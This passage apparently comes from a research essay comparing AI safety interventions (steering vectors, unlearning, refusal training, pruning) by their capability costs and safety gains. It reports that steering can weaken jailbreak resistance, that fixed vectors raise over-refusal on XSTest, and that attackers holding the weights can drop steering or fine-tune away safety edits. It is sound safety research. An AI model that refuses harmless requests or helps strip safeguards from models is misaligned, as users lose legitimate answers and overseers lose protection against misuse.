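These figures come from steering with an explicit constraint, which for most methods meant adding refused harmful requests to the examples used to compute the vector. Four of the methods were also tested without the constraint. Averaged over the four models, they lost 19 points of jailbreak safety without it and 16 with it, so the constraint helped only a little.

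Goyal and Daumé trace the problem to the model's activations. A jailbreak makes the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests also increases compliance with the jailbroken one. They found the same pattern when steering models to rely on the text in the prompt over memorized facts. Accuracy hardly changed when no text was supplied, but fell by 10 to 25 points when the text was misleading.

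This kind of damage may be avoidable. According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), it comes from one direction within the steering vector that contributes little to the intended effect, and removing that direction restores most of the lost safety. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to recognise unsafe activations and compute the smallest change that moves each one back towards the safe region, instead of using a fixed vector. They report that this preserved MMLU and GSM8K scores and avoided the over-refusal seen with fixed vectors. However, this approach depends heavily on the classifier. In *ALTSTEER*, a gate that used only one layer opened on nearly all inputs to a Qwen model.

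### Where each family's damage appears

The table collects one or two results for each family. "Not measured" means that these studies give no separate figure.

| Kind of damage | Steering | Unlearning | Refusal training | Pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss or perplexity on plain text | Mostly small (Goyal and Daumé) | Loss up 0.6% to 21% (Xiao and colleagues) | Not measured | Perplexity doubled after removing coding (Pochinkov and Schoots) |
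| Knowledge tests | 10 to 33 points of MMLU (O'Brien and colleagues) | 0.2 points of MMLU with PINT (Shkabrii and colleagues), 12 with RMU (Xiao and colleagues) | 1 to 23 points on a science test (*Safety Tax*) | Not measured |
| Written answers | 13 to 47 points of GSM8K (O'Brien and colleagues) | GSM8K at 90% with RMU, 0% with NPO (Fan and colleagues) | 4 to 43 points on a mathematics test (*Safety Tax*) | Largest loss in following instructions (Orgad and colleagues) |
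| Judge ratings | Coherence down 1.1 to 2.3 of 5 (Sprejer and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Over-refusal | Up 15 to 24 points on XSTest (O'Brien and colleagues) | Not measured | A known effect (Siddiqui and colleagues) | More refusals on personal finance (Orgad and colleagues) |
| Related knowledge or behaviour | Social behaviours down by up to 76% (*SteeringSafety*) | Related facts from 99% to 19% with RMU, 97% with PINT (Shkabrii and colleagues) | Not measured | Medicine and chemistry as if trained on 38% less compute (Shilov and colleagues) |

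The last entry concerns a model that researchers had prepared during pretraining for the later deletion, so ordinary pruning might do more harm.

The gaps in the table make it easy to accidentally choose a limit on capability loss that favours one family of methods. A limit on Wikipedia loss probably favours refusal training and gated steering, because encyclopaedia text seldom triggers either. It puts unlearning at a disadvantage, because unlearning often changes how the model predicts common words. A limit on multiple-choice accuracy also tends to favour refusal training, at least on models that answer without long reasoning. For reasoning models, a test with long written solutions puts refusal training at a disadvantage instead.

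A limit on over-refusal should favour unlearning, because wrong answers still count as compliance. A coherence limit favours unlearning and refusal training over steering, because the text they produce when they fail is usually still readable. Unlearning and pruning that removes knowledge do worst on tests of knowledge close to the target, while steering would do worst under a limit that included social behaviour. These are inferences from where damage has appeared, and a well-tuned method can be an exception, as PINT is on related facts.

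### Whether the families should share a budget

The argument against a shared budget is that removing a capability differs from suppressing it, and that an operator can turn steering up, down or off. On this view, comparing unlearning, refusal training and steering at a 2-point loss can't show which is best, because they serve different purposes. Seth and colleagues take a version of this position when they exclude steering from their table.

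A developer still has to choose, and users don't care which family made the model worse. Differences in purpose are real, but they belong in the measure of safety gain, not in the budget. Let T be a threat, meaning who might misuse the model and what access they have. The best result at budget b is then

G*(b, T) = the largest G(s, T) among all settings with C(s) ≤ b.

The budget stays the same for every family, and each family's gain depends on the threat.

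If an attacker can download the weights, steering at run time provides no safety gain, however much capability loss is allowed, because the attacker can leave it out. Refusal training, unlearning and pruning count only for the safety gain that remains after a little further training. If the attacker can only type jailbreak prompts into a hosted chatbot, all four methods are candidates, and resistance to relearning is irrelevant. A company that hosts the model but lets customers fine-tune it falls between these cases. It can still steer the model after fine-tuning, but it has to check that the old vector works on the new weights.

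Developers can also write steering into the weights, which makes it harder to remove, though its effect may not last. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tests this on five models by editing their weights to remove refusal, among other changes, and then fine-tuning them. Its subtitle describes the result as "behavioural recovery without weight-edit reversal". If safety edits behave the same way, fine-tuning a published model could remove its protection while leaving the edit in place.

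The tests of gain and cost must both be fair to every family of interventions. Refusal rates don't capture the benefit of unlearning, and WMDP scores don't capture the benefit of refusal training, because a refusal-trained model may still pick the right multiple-choice option. A fairer measure of gain is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets a correct and usable answer, which falls whether the model refuses or lacks the knowledge.

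For cost, a developer could count spoiled answers to its own users' harmless requests, whether the model refused, got the facts wrong or wrote nonsense. Take 1,000 such requests, of which 70 sound alarming and another 30 concern biology. With invented rates:

| Intervention | What it spoils | Spoiled answers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | 20% of alarming requests | 14 |
| Unlearning | 40% of biology requests | 12 |
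| Steering | 1.5% of all requests | 15 |

The three methods spoil about the same number of answers. For a company with 300 biology requests per 1,000 instead of 30, unlearning would spoil 120 answers per 1,000, while the numbers for the other two would hardly change. The benefit of being able to turn steering off can also be measured in spoiled answers. If the first company turns steering off for verified customers who send 80% of its requests, steering spoils only 3 answers per 1,000. The calculation of the safety gain then has to count misuse by those customers.

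A limit on capability loss doesn't account for some practical differences between methods. Constrained fine-tuning takes hours and needs the original training data, while a weight patch takes seconds but needs reference models. Steering requires control over the running model and can slow it down. A developer can rule out methods that are impractical for these reasons before comparing the rest.

The objection has more force against the idea that one family must win. Developers can combine them, and a combination may use the budget better. Under the small-change rule, suppose two equally good methods damage different abilities and stop different attacks, so that both their costs and their gains add up. Giving each half the budget yields

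2 × g·√(b / 2a) = √2 × g·√(b / a),

which is 41% more gain than either method achieves with the whole budget. If each alone blocks 30% of harmful requests for a 2-point loss, together they would block about 42%. If they stop the same attacks, or damage the same abilities, the advantage shrinks or disappears. Testing this requires running the combination at the same budget as each method alone.
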